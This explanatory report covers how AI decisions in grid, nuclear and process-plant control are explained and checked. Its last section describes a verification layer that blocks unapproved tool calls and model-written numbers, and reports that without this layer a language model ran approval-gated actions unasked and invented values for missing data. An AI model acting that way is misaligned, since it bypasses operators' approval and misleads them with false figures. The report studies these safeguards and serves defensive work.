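# AI that explains its decisions in safety-critical infrastructure, and how those explanations and decisions are verified

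## What is being controlled, and what should an AI's report contain?

Power grids, nuclear plants, railways, water works and air traffic control depend on operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and signals. An operator, the trained person in the control room who is responsible for the process, monitors that equipment on screens and intervenes when something goes out of limits. The companies that own the infrastructure, called owners here, have begun to add AI. Some of it advises the operator, and some controls the equipment directly. In both cases, people need to know what the AI decided, why, and how certain it was, and they need a way to check the answer before a wrong decision reaches a breaker or valve.

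### From the sensor to the office

Engineers often describe such a system with the Purdue model, which sorts industrial devices and networks into levels by their distance from the physical process. At a water works, a pressure sensor and a valve are at the bottom. One level up, a small computer called a controller reads the sensor and adjusts the valve automatically. Above that, a supervisory system collects readings from many controllers and shows them to the operator, who can change a setting or take over by hand. Databases of past readings come next, and the office network is at the top. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by nine agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), places existing and potential uses of AI on these levels.

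| Level | Equipment | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models and for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for detecting anomalies, balancing load or holding a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) systems, distributed control systems, operators' screens | Early detection of equipment trouble, with an alert to the operator |
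| 3: site-wide supervision | Historians (databases of past measurements), manufacturing execution systems | Prediction of maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office IT | Language models and AI agents for business processes; analysis of exported OT data; threat detection |

Hazardous plants also have an independent protective system, called a safety instrumented system. When a measurement reaches its limit, this system brings the equipment to a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing harm. It does not depend on any AI being right.

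Predictive models trained on measurements are the most common kind at Levels 0 to 3. Language models are used mostly in the office, on data exported from the plant. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can produce plausible falsehoods. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of that state's grid, is trying one on a task at some distance from the equipment. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, from CAISO, outlines a pilot in which a language model helps to verify requests for planned maintenance.

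### Advice and action

How an AI's output is used matters more to the operator than the level at which the AI runs. Advisory AI recommends an action, which a person takes or rejects. Active AI changes the physical process without a person approving each action.

GridOptions is an advisory tool in a control room of TenneT, which owns the Dutch high-voltage grid. It deals with congestion, which occurs when forecast power flows exceed what a line can carry. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version, which covered a part of the 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations. Each evening, the software used the next day's forecasts of generation and demand to calculate the line loadings for every relevant arrangement of those substations. It combined the best arrangements into schedules for the whole day, kept some 20 to 30 schedules that differed usefully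 from one another, and ran a fuller simulation of each. The operator then saw a table of the highest line loading in each hour, next to the same figures for the default arrangement. Operators still made the choice and directed the switching by telephone.

In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. The operators' trust in the tool was 69 out of 100, which the paper calls moderate. None of the sessions included a poor suggestion from the AI, so the study doesn't show whether the operators would have caught one.

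Swissgrid, which owns the Swiss high-voltage grid, has gone further by letting an AI tool activate power reserves itself. Generation and consumption must match at every moment to hold the grid's frequency at 50 hertz, and when they diverge, Swissgrid pays power producers and other suppliers to make up the difference. The tool, called Optimizer, forecasts the imbalance with machine learning and then selects the cheapest suitable mix from three kinds of reserve. It started in May 2024 as decision support. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because it took up too much of their time (Swissgrid, 2026), and at one point the company brought interns into the control centre to increase its use. In May 2025 Swissgrid turned the tool into an autopilot. According to the project page *Optimizer Autopilot*, the operator now "maintains an overview of the grid situation".

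Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting* (2025), a set of slides for the company's market partners, puts the autopilot's share of activations at 96%. The average forecast error fell from 81 megawatts under the operators to 51 under the autopilot, and projected annual costs fell from 256 to 198 million euros. These are Swissgrid's own figures. The slides also warn that a new pricing rule, due in January 2026, would give market participants a reason to correct imbalances themselves, and that the autopilot could then overshoot by correcting them a second time. A model trained on two years of history under the old rule could not anticipate that reaction. Swissgrid's engineers planned for the change with additional models, dashboards and joint training, but the forecast itself would not have alerted an operator.

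Active AI is also used in process plants. Yokogawa (2025), a maker of industrial control systems, reports that several of its AI agents directly control the removal of acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions still applied. In early results, which were still being evaluated when Yokogawa reported them, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas.

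CISA and its partners urge caution with AI that actively controls equipment, because a problem can escalate before the operator notices it. They advise limiting such control when no human is in the loop. Some grid companies are limiting AI to advice for now. Khan (2026), writing as chief strategy officer of PJM, which runs the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, said in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, railways and air traffic control, places a stage of "human–AI co-learning" between full human control and full AI control, according to CORDIS's progress report, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*.

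### Explainability, interpretability, transparency

Engineers and regulators use these words loosely and sometimes interchangeably. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, an AI system is explainable if it can convey the main factors behind its results in terms that people can follow. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026), a paper by engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, adopts that definition and applies it at two scales. A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. One of the paper's examples of a global explanation is that, in a model of passengers' choices, longer trips make passengers more likely to choose an express train.

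CISA and its partners use "explainability" for individual decisions and "transparency" for openness about how the whole system was developed and how it operates. A global explanation of the passenger model, which the Alstom engineers count as explainability, is therefore closer to what the agencies call transparency. The engineers also call decision trees and linear models "transparent by design", which describes the models' mathematics rather than what a vendor discloses.

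This report uses "interpretable" in that last sense. An interpretable model is one whose workings a competent person can read and follow. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. Either kind of explanation is faithful if it states the factors that actually produced the output, which a merely plausible explanation may not do. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods can misrepresent the model's reasoning. They consider an interpretable model the only safe way, for now, to be sure of an explanation. They add that railways currently use AI only in applications that are not safety-critical.

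### What the security agencies warn of

The agencies' December 2025 guidance lists poor explainability as a risk because engineers who cannot follow how a model reached its output have trouble diagnosing a fault, correcting it or auditing the system afterwards. Recovery then takes longer, and the plant may stand idle.

False alarms can cause needless shutdowns and distract operators, who may then make mistakes of their own. The agencies ask owners to compare the number of false alarms with the base rate of real events, because even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy hours. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, the detector will raise about ten false alarms and one true one in that time. Operators will learn from experience to ignore it.

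Operators who depend on AI can miss safety-related information when the AI misses it, and over time they lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. CISA and its partners recommend training people to check AI output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. They also recommend that operators ask for AI outputs that come with clear documentation of how the system reached its decision.

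The agencies recommend explainable AI as a remedy, even though they say it is "an open question" whether explanation tools, which exist to help AI developers understand a model, would be adequate for OT. They also give no incident data or experiments to support their list of risks, so it should count as expert judgement. Following the guidance is voluntary; binding duties come from laws and regulators.

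### A specimen report

The following example of what an operator might reasonably ask for uses two terms from grid operation. Grid companies follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after the loss of any single element, such as a line or a transformer. A busbar coupler is a switch that joins two busbars, the common conductors in a substation to which lines connect. Opening the coupler splits the substation electrically and redistributes power over the surrounding lines.

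**Constructed specimen: all names and figures are fictitious.**

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and status | 14:00. Advice only. Nothing switches without the operator's approval. |
| Problem | The 110 kV line Aster–Birch is at 94% of its thermal limit. Forecast: above 100% in 18 minutes, at 14:18; possibly as early as 14:13. |
| Recommended action | Open the busbar coupler at Birch. Start by 14:10; switching takes about three minutes. Expected peak on Aster–Birch afterwards: 91%. |
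| Reason | The parallel line Aster–Dale tripped at 13:52. Solar output near Aster is 25 MW above forecast and rising. With the coupler open, the route through Birch is less direct and part of the power moves to the line Aster–Elm. |
| Confidence | 85% that Aster–Birch exceeds its limit by 14:30 if nobody acts. Of 212 earlier forecasts stated at 80–90%, 178 proved right (84%). |
| Checks passed | Full load flow with the coupler open: no overload and all voltages within limits, both now and after the loss of any one further element (highest loading 97%, on Cedar–Birch). Remote control of the coupler available. No crew at work in the substation. |
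| Checks not run | Dynamic stability. Protection settings. |
| If nobody acts | Loading peaks at 108% at about 14:40. If protection disconnects the line, Cedar–Birch rises to 115% and may disconnect too. |
| Alternative | Reduce solar output near Aster by 30 MW by 14:10. No switching, but the solar parks need compensation. |
| To decline | Press "Decline" or do nothing. The coupler stays closed and the overload alarm stays on. New calculation at 14:05. Giving a reason is optional. |

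The operator has ten minutes to decide, since switching takes time and the overload may come early. The specimen therefore gives one recommendation and one alternative, whereas GridOptions offers dozens of schedules. Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT's operators think aloud in two control-room sessions and found that the operators' decisions depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. A day ahead, forecasts diverge and it is too early to commit to a plan, but close to real time the problem is clear and the operator quickly needs one workable plan. Their designs for such exchanges are proposals. The first version of GridOptions could take an hour to compute and was not built for an 18-minute warning.

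The entry under "Reason" describes the grid, so an engineer could confirm every word of it and still not know why the AI picked that coupler. The software may have compared all the options and picked the one that gave the lowest loading, or it may have picked this coupler because operators opened it on most of the similar days in its training data. The entry would read the same in both cases, but it would be a faithful explanation only in the first.

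The 85% is the probability of an overload if nobody acts, but an operator in a hurry could easily mistake it for the probability that opening the coupler is the right move. Optimisation does not automatically produce such a number. *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for planning switching on TenneT's grid that treats the forecasts of generation and demand as fixed. The method gives a loading for each line but no probability, so a stated confidence would have to come from a separate calculation.

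They also state the limits of their check, which uses a simplified load flow known as the DC approximation. A loading below 100% in that calculation does not establish that voltages will be acceptable, that the grid will remain stable after a disturbance or that protective devices will respond correctly. GridOptions adds a full AC load flow, which covers the voltages, before the operator sees a schedule. The separate row for checks that nobody has run is needed because a row of passed checks can look complete when it is not.

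Groeneveld and colleagues note that switching wears equipment and carries a small risk of failure or human error, so an operator needs to see what happens without switching. GridOptions shows the default arrangement beside its proposals. The AI in the specimen is advisory, so if the operator declines its proposal, the equipment stays as it was. An active AI acts without asking for approval, so the operator needs an override and a dependable fallback. In both cases a log should record the inputs, the output and the time. CISA and its partners ask that the log record the AI under its own identity, so that investigators can later tell its actions from those of a person or an ordinary machine.

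## How can an AI's reasons be built into its method?

The reason in the specimen report would be more convincing if the software had needed it to reach its recommendation. Engineers have come closest to this in fault diagnosis, where they already have equations describing how healthy equipment behaves. PRO-AID, a diagnostic tool from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, compares those equations with sensor readings and identifies the fault that would explain any mismatch.

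### Diagnosis from physical laws

Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024), in *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, describe the method and one test of it. PRO-AID contains a model of each component in good order, which rests on the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. Engineers fit the remaining parameters to data from the plant. Each model implies a relation that the readings must satisfy as long as nothing is broken. In a heat exchanger, for example, the hot stream loses as much heat as the cold stream gains, provided that little escapes to the surroundings. In a simple form:

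$$r = F_h\,c\,(T_{h,\text{in}} - T_{h,\text{out}}) - F_c\,c\,(T_{c,\text{out}} - T_{c,\text{in}})$$

*F* is the flow of the hot or cold stream, *c* is the heat capacity of the fluid, and *T* is the temperature at each inlet and outlet. Engineers call the difference *r* a residual, and in a healthy exchanger it is zero. Suppose the flows are equal, and the hot stream cools from 300 to 220 °C while the cold stream warms from 180 to 260 °C. Both temperatures change by 80 degrees, so *r* is zero. If the thermometer at the hot outlet then reads 10 degrees too high, the hot stream seems to have cooled by only 70 degrees, and *r* is no longer zero.

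That residual alone isn't enough to identify the fault, because an error in any of the thermometers or flow readings would also change it. PRO-AID therefore calculates several versions of the residual. It can replace a real temperature reading with a "virtual sensor", a value calculated from the other readings and the conservation laws, so that the check doesn't depend on the replaced sensor. Each possible fault should change a particular set of residuals, called its signature.

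The test took place at Argonne, on a loop that purifies liquid sodium. A heat exchanger cools the sodium on its way to a filter and reheats it on the way back. Operators added 10 °C to the output of TC 117, the thermocouple at the exchanger's hot outlet. About a minute later, five residuals became active. The delay comes from a statistical test that keeps ordinary measurement noise from triggering a diagnosis.

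| Residual | Relation | Thermocouple replaced by a virtual sensor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Heat balance | None | Active |
| R2 | Heat transfer | None | Active |
| R3 | Heat transfer | TC 114 | Active |
| R4 | Probably heat transfer | Probably TC 117 | Inactive |
| R5 | Heat transfer | TC 119 | Active |
| R6 | Heat transfer | TC 116 | Active |

The pattern matched only one fault, an error in TC 117. PRO-AID's developers call ruling out the other faults "exoneration". R3 does not use TC 114's reading, so it would have stayed near zero if TC 114 had been the faulty sensor. R3 was active, so a fault in TC 114 alone can't explain the data. R5 rules out TC 119 in the same way, and R6 rules out TC 116. The paper does not explicitly describe R4, but the numbering suggests that it is the version without TC 117, which would explain why it stayed inactive.

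The two kinds of relation also help to distinguish a bad sensor from a bad exchanger. Deposits on the exchanger's walls would reduce the heat passing between the streams and disturb the heat-transfer residuals, but the heat balance would still hold because whatever heat leaves one stream enters the other. An operator can check each of these steps against the readings. However, the published test covered only a single fault in a single sensor, not a fouled exchanger or two faults at once.

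### The language model on top

Dave and colleagues used GPT-4, a language model, to put the diagnosis into words and answer questions about it. When they asked why PRO-AID had ruled out the other faults, GPT-4's answer was that those faults would have activated different residuals. The answer is true, but it doesn't show an operator which residual ruled out which sensor. Its list of rejected faults also goes from F4 to F7, omitting F5 as well as the diagnosed fault, F6. Dave and colleagues do not comment on the missing F5.

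GPT-4 did worse with TC 119, a healthy thermocouple. It described the readings as "becoming less consistent over time" and then concluded that the sensor was operating normally. The paper counts this answer as correct, and the conclusion was right, but the evidence GPT-4 gave for it suggested a fault. PRO-AID had cleared TC 119 because R5 was active without it, which is a sound reason, but GPT-4 gave the operator a different and worse one.

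A language model can do more damage if it makes the diagnosis as well as describing it. Kim (2026), in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, tested seven recent language models on 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant. The models identified the fault in 64.7% of cases on their own and in 77.4% when they also received a specialised diagnostic program's answer. The program alone identified it in 83.3%. In 295 cases the program could have corrected a language model's mistake, but in 140 of them the final answer was still wrong. Owners therefore have good reason to let the diagnostic program make the diagnosis and to use the language model only to describe it.

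### PRO-AID since 2024

In July 2024, PRO-AID's web page already listed ranked fault probabilities and studies with operators, and Argonne National Laboratory has since added language and vision models to the description. The vision model converts a plant's piping diagram into the input file from which PRO-AID assembles its equations. The laboratory also reports successful diagnoses on several light-water reactors, the most common type of nuclear plant, and work with data from two US utilities. It publishes no rates of missed faults or false alarms for these applications, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well the sodium result applies to a power station.

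Engineers can also use the signatures before they install anything. Argonne National Laboratory's *AI/ML High-Pressure Feedwater System* uses PRO-AID to determine which faults in two feedwater heaters a commercial reactor's existing sensors could distinguish. If two faults have the same signature, the plant needs another sensor to tell them apart. New sensors need cables, which are expensive to lay in an existing reactor.

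The Advanced Sensors and Instrumentation program's *ASI Summary of Accomplishments* (2026) describes a US government project that plans to use PRO-AID's diagnostic algorithms to help monitor the vessel of a very small gas-cooled reactor. So far, the team has reported on a neural network that estimates conditions in the vessel wall from a few sensors, and on an alarm for readings that differ from those estimates. If PRO-AID is added, its logic will remain readable, but some of its inputs may come from a neural network whose reasoning can't be read in the same way.

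Language models may reduce the expert time needed to write the underlying model. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) presents a method in which a language model reads a nuclear system's documentation and drafts a diagram of what each function depends on. In five runs, it extracted more than 90% of the critical logic correctly. Someone must still find the remaining errors, because a diagnosis can follow correctly from the diagram and be wrong because the diagram is wrong.

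### Explaining a controller that looks ahead

A controller that uses model predictive control acts on forecasts, whereas a diagnosis explains something that has already happened. At each step, the controller predicts how the process will develop over the coming hours and calculates the sequence of actions that best meets its objective within the limits. It carries out only the first action, then repeats the calculation with new measurements. It may start heating a building that is still warm, and current readings alone won't explain why.

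*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) takes the explanation from the optimisation. For every hard limit, the solver returns a multiplier, a number that indicates how much the cost would fall if that limit were slightly looser. The multiplier is zero if the limit has no influence on the solution. The explanation program picks the limit with the largest multiplier, relative to a threshold, then removes that limit and solves the problem again. If the current action changes and the process would cross the removed limit, the program names that limit as the cause. Otherwise it tests other explanations, such as lower cost or a pattern in past data. It adds background from a map of physical relations, and GPT-4o writes the text.

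This test would suit the decision to open the busbar coupler in the specimen report, if the software made that decision by optimisation. An engineer could remove the thermal limit on Aster–Birch, rerun the calculation and see whether the result still included opening the coupler.

The paper's main example is a simulated greenhouse whose controller turns on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME, which approximates a model's behaviour around one output with a simpler model, attributed this to low temperatures inside and outside. The new program gave a much more useful explanation, that the outside temperature would fall to 5 °C with no sun and that, without heating, the greenhouse would reach 17.5 °C by 10:30, below its minimum of 18 °C. But the explanation labels 18 °C a safety limit, while in the paper's own specification the safety limit is 14 °C and 18 °C is the bottom of the comfort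 range. An operator might respond quite differently to a breach of the safety limit than to a drop below the comfort range.

Naagarajan and colleagues evaluated 176 situations from the greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and the Tennessee Eastman plant. They scored an explanation's accuracy by how closely it resembled a reference annotated by people. In the greenhouse, the program scored 0.478 out of 1, against 0.311 for LIME and 0.304 for SHAP, which uses the Shapley values described below. Tuning the thresholds to each site raised the scores for the other two applications from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9. Seven experts, four of them control engineers, rated the explanations 3.3 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.1 for usefulness, but agreed little with one another.

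The program sometimes attributed an action to current conditions when the controller had taken it because of a forecast. Such misattribution reached 45% in the greenhouse and 30% in the chemical plant, even though the method is meant to explain such actions. One cause was that the historical data contained too few cold snaps to reveal the pattern. The counterfactual calculation also relies on the controller's model of the plant, so if that model is wrong, an accurate explanation of the controller's decision can still be misleading about the plant. Finally, the method needs access to the controller's optimisation problem, but a vendor may not provide that access, and many learned controllers have no such problem.

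### "Why?" and "why can't you?"

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) applies the same principle to robots. A logical program makes the high-level decisions. It stores goals and beliefs, such as "there is an obstacle ahead", and chooses among plans that people have written in advance. Neural networks do narrower jobs such as recognising objects in images. All information passes through, or is copied to, a central unit that makes the decisions and keeps the records it uses to build explanations.

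One example is a wheeled rover that measures radiation in a nuclear waste store. The rover heads for waypoint B, detects an obstacle and goes to waypoint C instead. If the operator asks why, the central unit can retrieve the belief about the obstacle and the rule against collisions, which together triggered the new plan. It could also show the camera image, which matters because the belief may be false. If the rover mistook a smudge on the lens for an obstacle, the explanation could be faithful to its reasoning even though the detour was unnecessary.

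An inspector might instead ask why the rover can't go to a waypoint close to a waste drum. Nothing has happened yet, so there is no record to retrieve. The central unit would submit the instruction to the decision program as a dry run, find which condition blocks it, and report that the waypoint is closer to a drum than the rules allow. Inspectors could test a list of forbidden actions this way before the rover moves.

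The logical program is also well suited to model checking, which examines every possible run of a program to prove whether a stated property always holds. Such a proof covers the program's decisions but not the accuracy of the sensors they rely on. The architecture is a proposal. Luckcuck and colleagues had not built it or tested its explanations with operators, and a working version would need changes to the decision program to allow dry runs.

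### Attribution after the fact

Many learned models contain no balance equations, limits or plans that could explain their outputs. Engineers can still apply a post-hoc method that assigns each input a share of the output. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) recommends this for models that monitor the power grid for cyberattacks. If message timing accounts for most of an alarm, the operator should suspect the communications network. If voltages and currents account for most of it, a physical disturbance is more likely.

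A common way to make the division is the Shapley value, which SHAP calculates or approximates:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and *S* is any group of them that excludes input *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the numerator is the change in output when input *i* is added to *S*. The denominator is the number of groups the size of *S* that the other inputs can form. Dividing by it averages the change over groups of equal size, and the factor 1/*n* then averages over the possible sizes. Revealing the inputs one by one in every possible order and averaging the change when *i* appears gives the same result.

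Take a fictitious model that scores the risk of a pump failure from 0 to 100, using vibration, bearing temperature and load.

| Known inputs | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Vibration | 40 |
| Temperature | 30 |
| Load | 10 |
| Vibration and temperature | 60 |
| Vibration and load | 50 |
| Temperature and load | 30 |
| All three | 70 |

Vibration adds 30 points when nothing else is known, 30 when temperature is known, 40 when load is known and 40 when both are. The weights are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, so vibration's Shapley value is 10 + 5 + 6.7 + 13.3 = 35. The same calculation gives 20 for temperature and 5 for load. The three values add up to 60, the difference between the starting score of 10 and the final score of 70.

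Most models can't run when only some inputs are known, so the software has to fill in the missing values. When sensors are correlated, the explanation depends on how it does this. Suppose two thermometers, A and B, sit on the same pipe, and a model uses only A. The model's score is 10 on average and 70 now. If the software infers a missing reading from the other thermometer, then knowing B alone is enough to produce a score of 70, and the 60-point increase is split equally between A and B. An engineer would conclude that the model relies on B, although disconnecting B wouldn't change the score.

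The software can instead fill the gap with a reading from an unrelated moment. A then correctly receives all 60 points. But if a model uses both thermometers, this can produce readings such as 300 and 220 °C on the same piece of pipe. A healthy plant would never show such a pair, and a fault detector may raise its score just because they differ. The attribution would then partly reflect faults the explanation software created. Because sensors in a plant measure the same process, their readings are nearly always correlated, so an owner should ask a vendor which method it uses.

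Some detectors' alarm scores can be broken down more directly by sensor. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs abnormal data badly, so the sum of the squared errors serves as the alarm score. Each sensor's share is its own squared error, which Zografopoulos and colleagues compare with that sensor's usual error. The shares add up exactly to the score, but the sensor with the largest share may not be the faulty one, because one false reading can spoil the reconstruction of its neighbours.

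### An air traffic agent

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) applied a different post-hoc method to an agent that learned by trial and error. The agent steers one simulated aircraft across a square of 40 by 40 nautical miles with a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step it can turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right or fly straight. A neural network estimates the future reward of each choice, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate.

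The software explains a decision by calculating how much a small change in each input would change that highest estimate. On a sample flight, the position of the no-fly zone had the most influence while the aircraft was passing it, and the distance to the target had the most near the end. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the target.

The set-up supports a weaker conclusion. The no-fly zone stays in the same place throughout the experiment as described, so training gave the network no evidence of what would happen if the zone moved, and the network's sensitivity to the zone's coordinates may mean very little. The distance to the target follows from the aircraft's position, so changing one while holding the other fixed describes a situation that can't exist. The method measures how much the value of the best action would change, which doesn't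 explain why a left turn was better than a right turn. The bars on the chart look reasonable, but the study did not test them against the agent's behaviour or show them to air traffic controllers.

### Should owners insist on interpretable models?

The main argument for requiring built-in reasons is that a post-hoc method adds a second possible source of error. An operator usually can't tell when an attribution is misleading, and a control room doesn't have time to test whether it is faithful. PRO-AID derives its diagnosis and its explanation from the same residuals. An engineer can also find out in advance which faults it will confuse, and can trace a mistake to a particular equation or sensor.

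Interpretable models may perform worse than opaque ones, which is the usual objection to them, but the loss varies from task to task and sometimes there may be none. Mehmeti and colleagues describe such a trade-off for air traffic control, where simple models may miss important aspects of the task. In Kim's experiment, however, the diagnostic program that outperformed the language models was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted measurements and is among the easiest models to inspect. That comparison comes from one simulated plant and does not show how the regression would fare against the best specialised neural network. For recognising an obstacle in a camera image, nobody has a comparably simple model that works well.

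Zografopoulos and colleagues point out that an interpretable model can still be unfit for use if it fails when conditions change, gives poorly calibrated confidence estimates or depends on poor data. A decision tree with thousands of branches is readable in principle, but no operator could follow it in the ten minutes the specimen report allows. And if an owner rejects an accurate forecast because nobody can read the model behind it, the operators have to work with a worse forecast, which creates its own safety risks.

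Built-in reasons are most worth insisting on when the system chooses an action, because the limits, rules and available equipment are usually explicit at that step and an optimiser or a logical program can use them directly. Learned models are easier to justify for forecasts and images, whose results people can later compare with what happened. Luckcuck and colleagues divide their rover's software this way. Post-hoc attributions can help engineers find faults in a model, such as a strong dependence on an irrelevant sensor, but an operator shouldn't rely on them to approve a switching action.

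## How can a language model summarise a decision without inventing facts?

A language model can turn a diagnosis, a forecast or a list of attributions into a few sentences that an operator can read in seconds, but a false sentence reads as smoothly as a true one. In the PRO-AID test, GPT-4 gave a bad reason for a correct conclusion. An engineer who knew the method could have spotted that mistake, but a wrong number is harder to notice because it looks plausible.

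*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes how a language model can receive the right figure and still print a different one. It might report that the Philippine economy grew by 6% in 2024 when the official figure was 5.7%. An error of the same proportion would turn a line loading of 97% into 102%, and an operator would look for a way to fix an overload that didn't exist.

A summary can also get units wrong. Grid software often gives voltages "per unit", as a fraction of the nominal value. On a 110 kV line, 0.93 per unit is about 102 kV, which is too low if the limit is 0.95. If a summary drops the unit or replaces it with kilovolts, the operator may not recognise the problem.

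Missing data can be worse, because it may be mistaken for a sign that nothing is wrong. When a load-flow calculation fails to find a solution, it produces no list of overloads. A program that counts overloads will then get zero, and a language model may write that the grid has none. CISA and its partners say that giving operators false information can lead to unsafe operating conditions, equipment damage and halted production.

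### One request to the Greek grid assistant

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) presents a prototype assistant for grid control rooms in which the language model isn't allowed to write numbers. The assistant answers questions using a digital twin, a computer model of a physical system that is kept up to date with measurements. This twin represents the Greek transmission network as 35 buses (the nodes where lines meet) and 46 lines. A verification layer sits between the language model and the twin. This layer is software outside the AI that checks the AI's output and can block it.

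Suppose an operator asks which line was most heavily loaded at 14:00 yesterday. The language model has nine tools, including data retrieval, network topology and simulation. It must reply in a fixed format with either a request to run a tool or a final answer. Here it should request a grid simulation and fill in the date and time.

The verification layer first checks that the tool is on the approved list and that the arguments have the right form. It rejects an impossible date, for example, before anything runs. It also blocks repeated calls and stops the model after five steps. The simulation only reads data, so it can start without the operator's approval.

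The simulation software takes the measured load and generation for that hour, distributes them over the network and solves a full AC load flow. If a measurement is missing, the software leaves it missing and marks the result as incomplete. If the calculation finds no solution, the software reports the assessment as unavailable, so the operator doesn't see a misleading count of zero violations.

Other software then condenses the results into numbered facts, each with its variable, value, unit, time and source. In this example, F1 might be the number of overloaded lines and F2 the highest loading. The language model can read these facts but may cite them only by number, for example "The highest line loading was F2." The layer replaces F2 with the value and unit. If the model writes a number itself or cites a fact that doesn't exist, the layer discards its text and prints a standard summary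 instead.

Each answer ends with a list of the cited facts and a line that names the tool and its arguments, so the operator can see which hour the simulation covered. For questions about a series of measurements, the layer also counts the samples. If fewer than half of the expected samples are present, it replaces the answer with a notice that the data are incomplete.

Three of the tools need the operator's approval. One simulates the loss of a line, and the other two start forecasts. When the model requests one of these tools, the layer issues a single-use token. The token expires after five minutes by default and is valid only for that user, session, tool and set of arguments. The operator approves the request through a separate prompt, and typing "yes" in the chat is not enough. None of the three tools can operate a breaker or change anything else on the real grid.

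### What the tests found

Mylonas and colleagues wrote 118 tasks, including simple data requests, malformed requests and tasks with missing data. They ran each task five times, for a total of 590 runs, with their main model, Mistral-Nemo, which is fairly small and runs on the company's own hardware. The model chose the right tool and arguments in 299 of the 310 runs that tested this (96.5%), and the assistant completed the task in 553 of the 590 runs (93.7%). Another five answers were too ambiguous for automatic scoring. Two of the researchers reviewed them and accepted four, which raises the success rate to 94.4%.

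The assistant also had to obey four rules in every run:

- Only tools on the approved list may run.
- The model may not exceed its limit of steps.
- No tool that needs approval may run without it.
- Every number in an answer must come from the software's results or from the checked arguments.

None of the 590 runs broke a rule. Mylonas and colleagues then ran the tasks three times on each of four language models, for a total of 1,416 runs, and again found no violation. The first three rules applied to all 1,416 runs, although only 180 involved a task that needed approval. The rule about numbers applied to the 796 runs that ended in an answer. Task success ranged from 89.8% to 94.1% across the models. The main model did best, but the researchers had developed the prompt with it.

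The adversarial tasks, which used hostile requests, corrupted data and unreliable services, did not get the assistant to break any of the four rules.

To find out how much the layer contributed, the researchers removed it and gave the same model direct access to the tools. In another version, they kept the layer and replaced the language model with a simple program that chose tools by fixed rules. Each version ran the 118 tasks three times. In the table, routine questions are those the assistant should answer from the data or a simulation.

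| Result | Full assistant | Without the layer | Without the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an unapproved action | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Answers whose numbers all had support | 199 of 199 | 107 of 273 | 199 of 199 |
| Right tool, routine questions | 96.8% | 95.2% | 77.4% |
| Task success, routine questions | 92.5% | 47.3% | 77.4% |
| Task success, all tasks | 94.1% | 29.1% | 82.2% |

Without the layer, the model carried out the action in all 45 runs that required approval. All the numbers were supported in only 39.2% of its answers. It made up values in all 30 runs with missing data.

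The 39.2% reflects the loss of several protections at once, so it doesn't measure how often a language model misquotes a figure. The version without the layer received long raw outputs and had no numbered facts or notices about missing data. In a separate test on 44 tasks with numerical answers, Mylonas and colleagues switched off only the condensed results and the final check of the text, and all numbers still had support in 123 of 132 runs (93.2%). The overall success rate of 29.1% also makes the unprotected model look slightly worse than it is, since some tasks could succeed only with a notice or an approval prompt that the layer produces. The routine questions give a better comparison, and on those the layer roughly doubled the success rate.

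The layer's checks take 12 to 16 milliseconds of a request that lasts about two seconds, so leaving them out would save little time.

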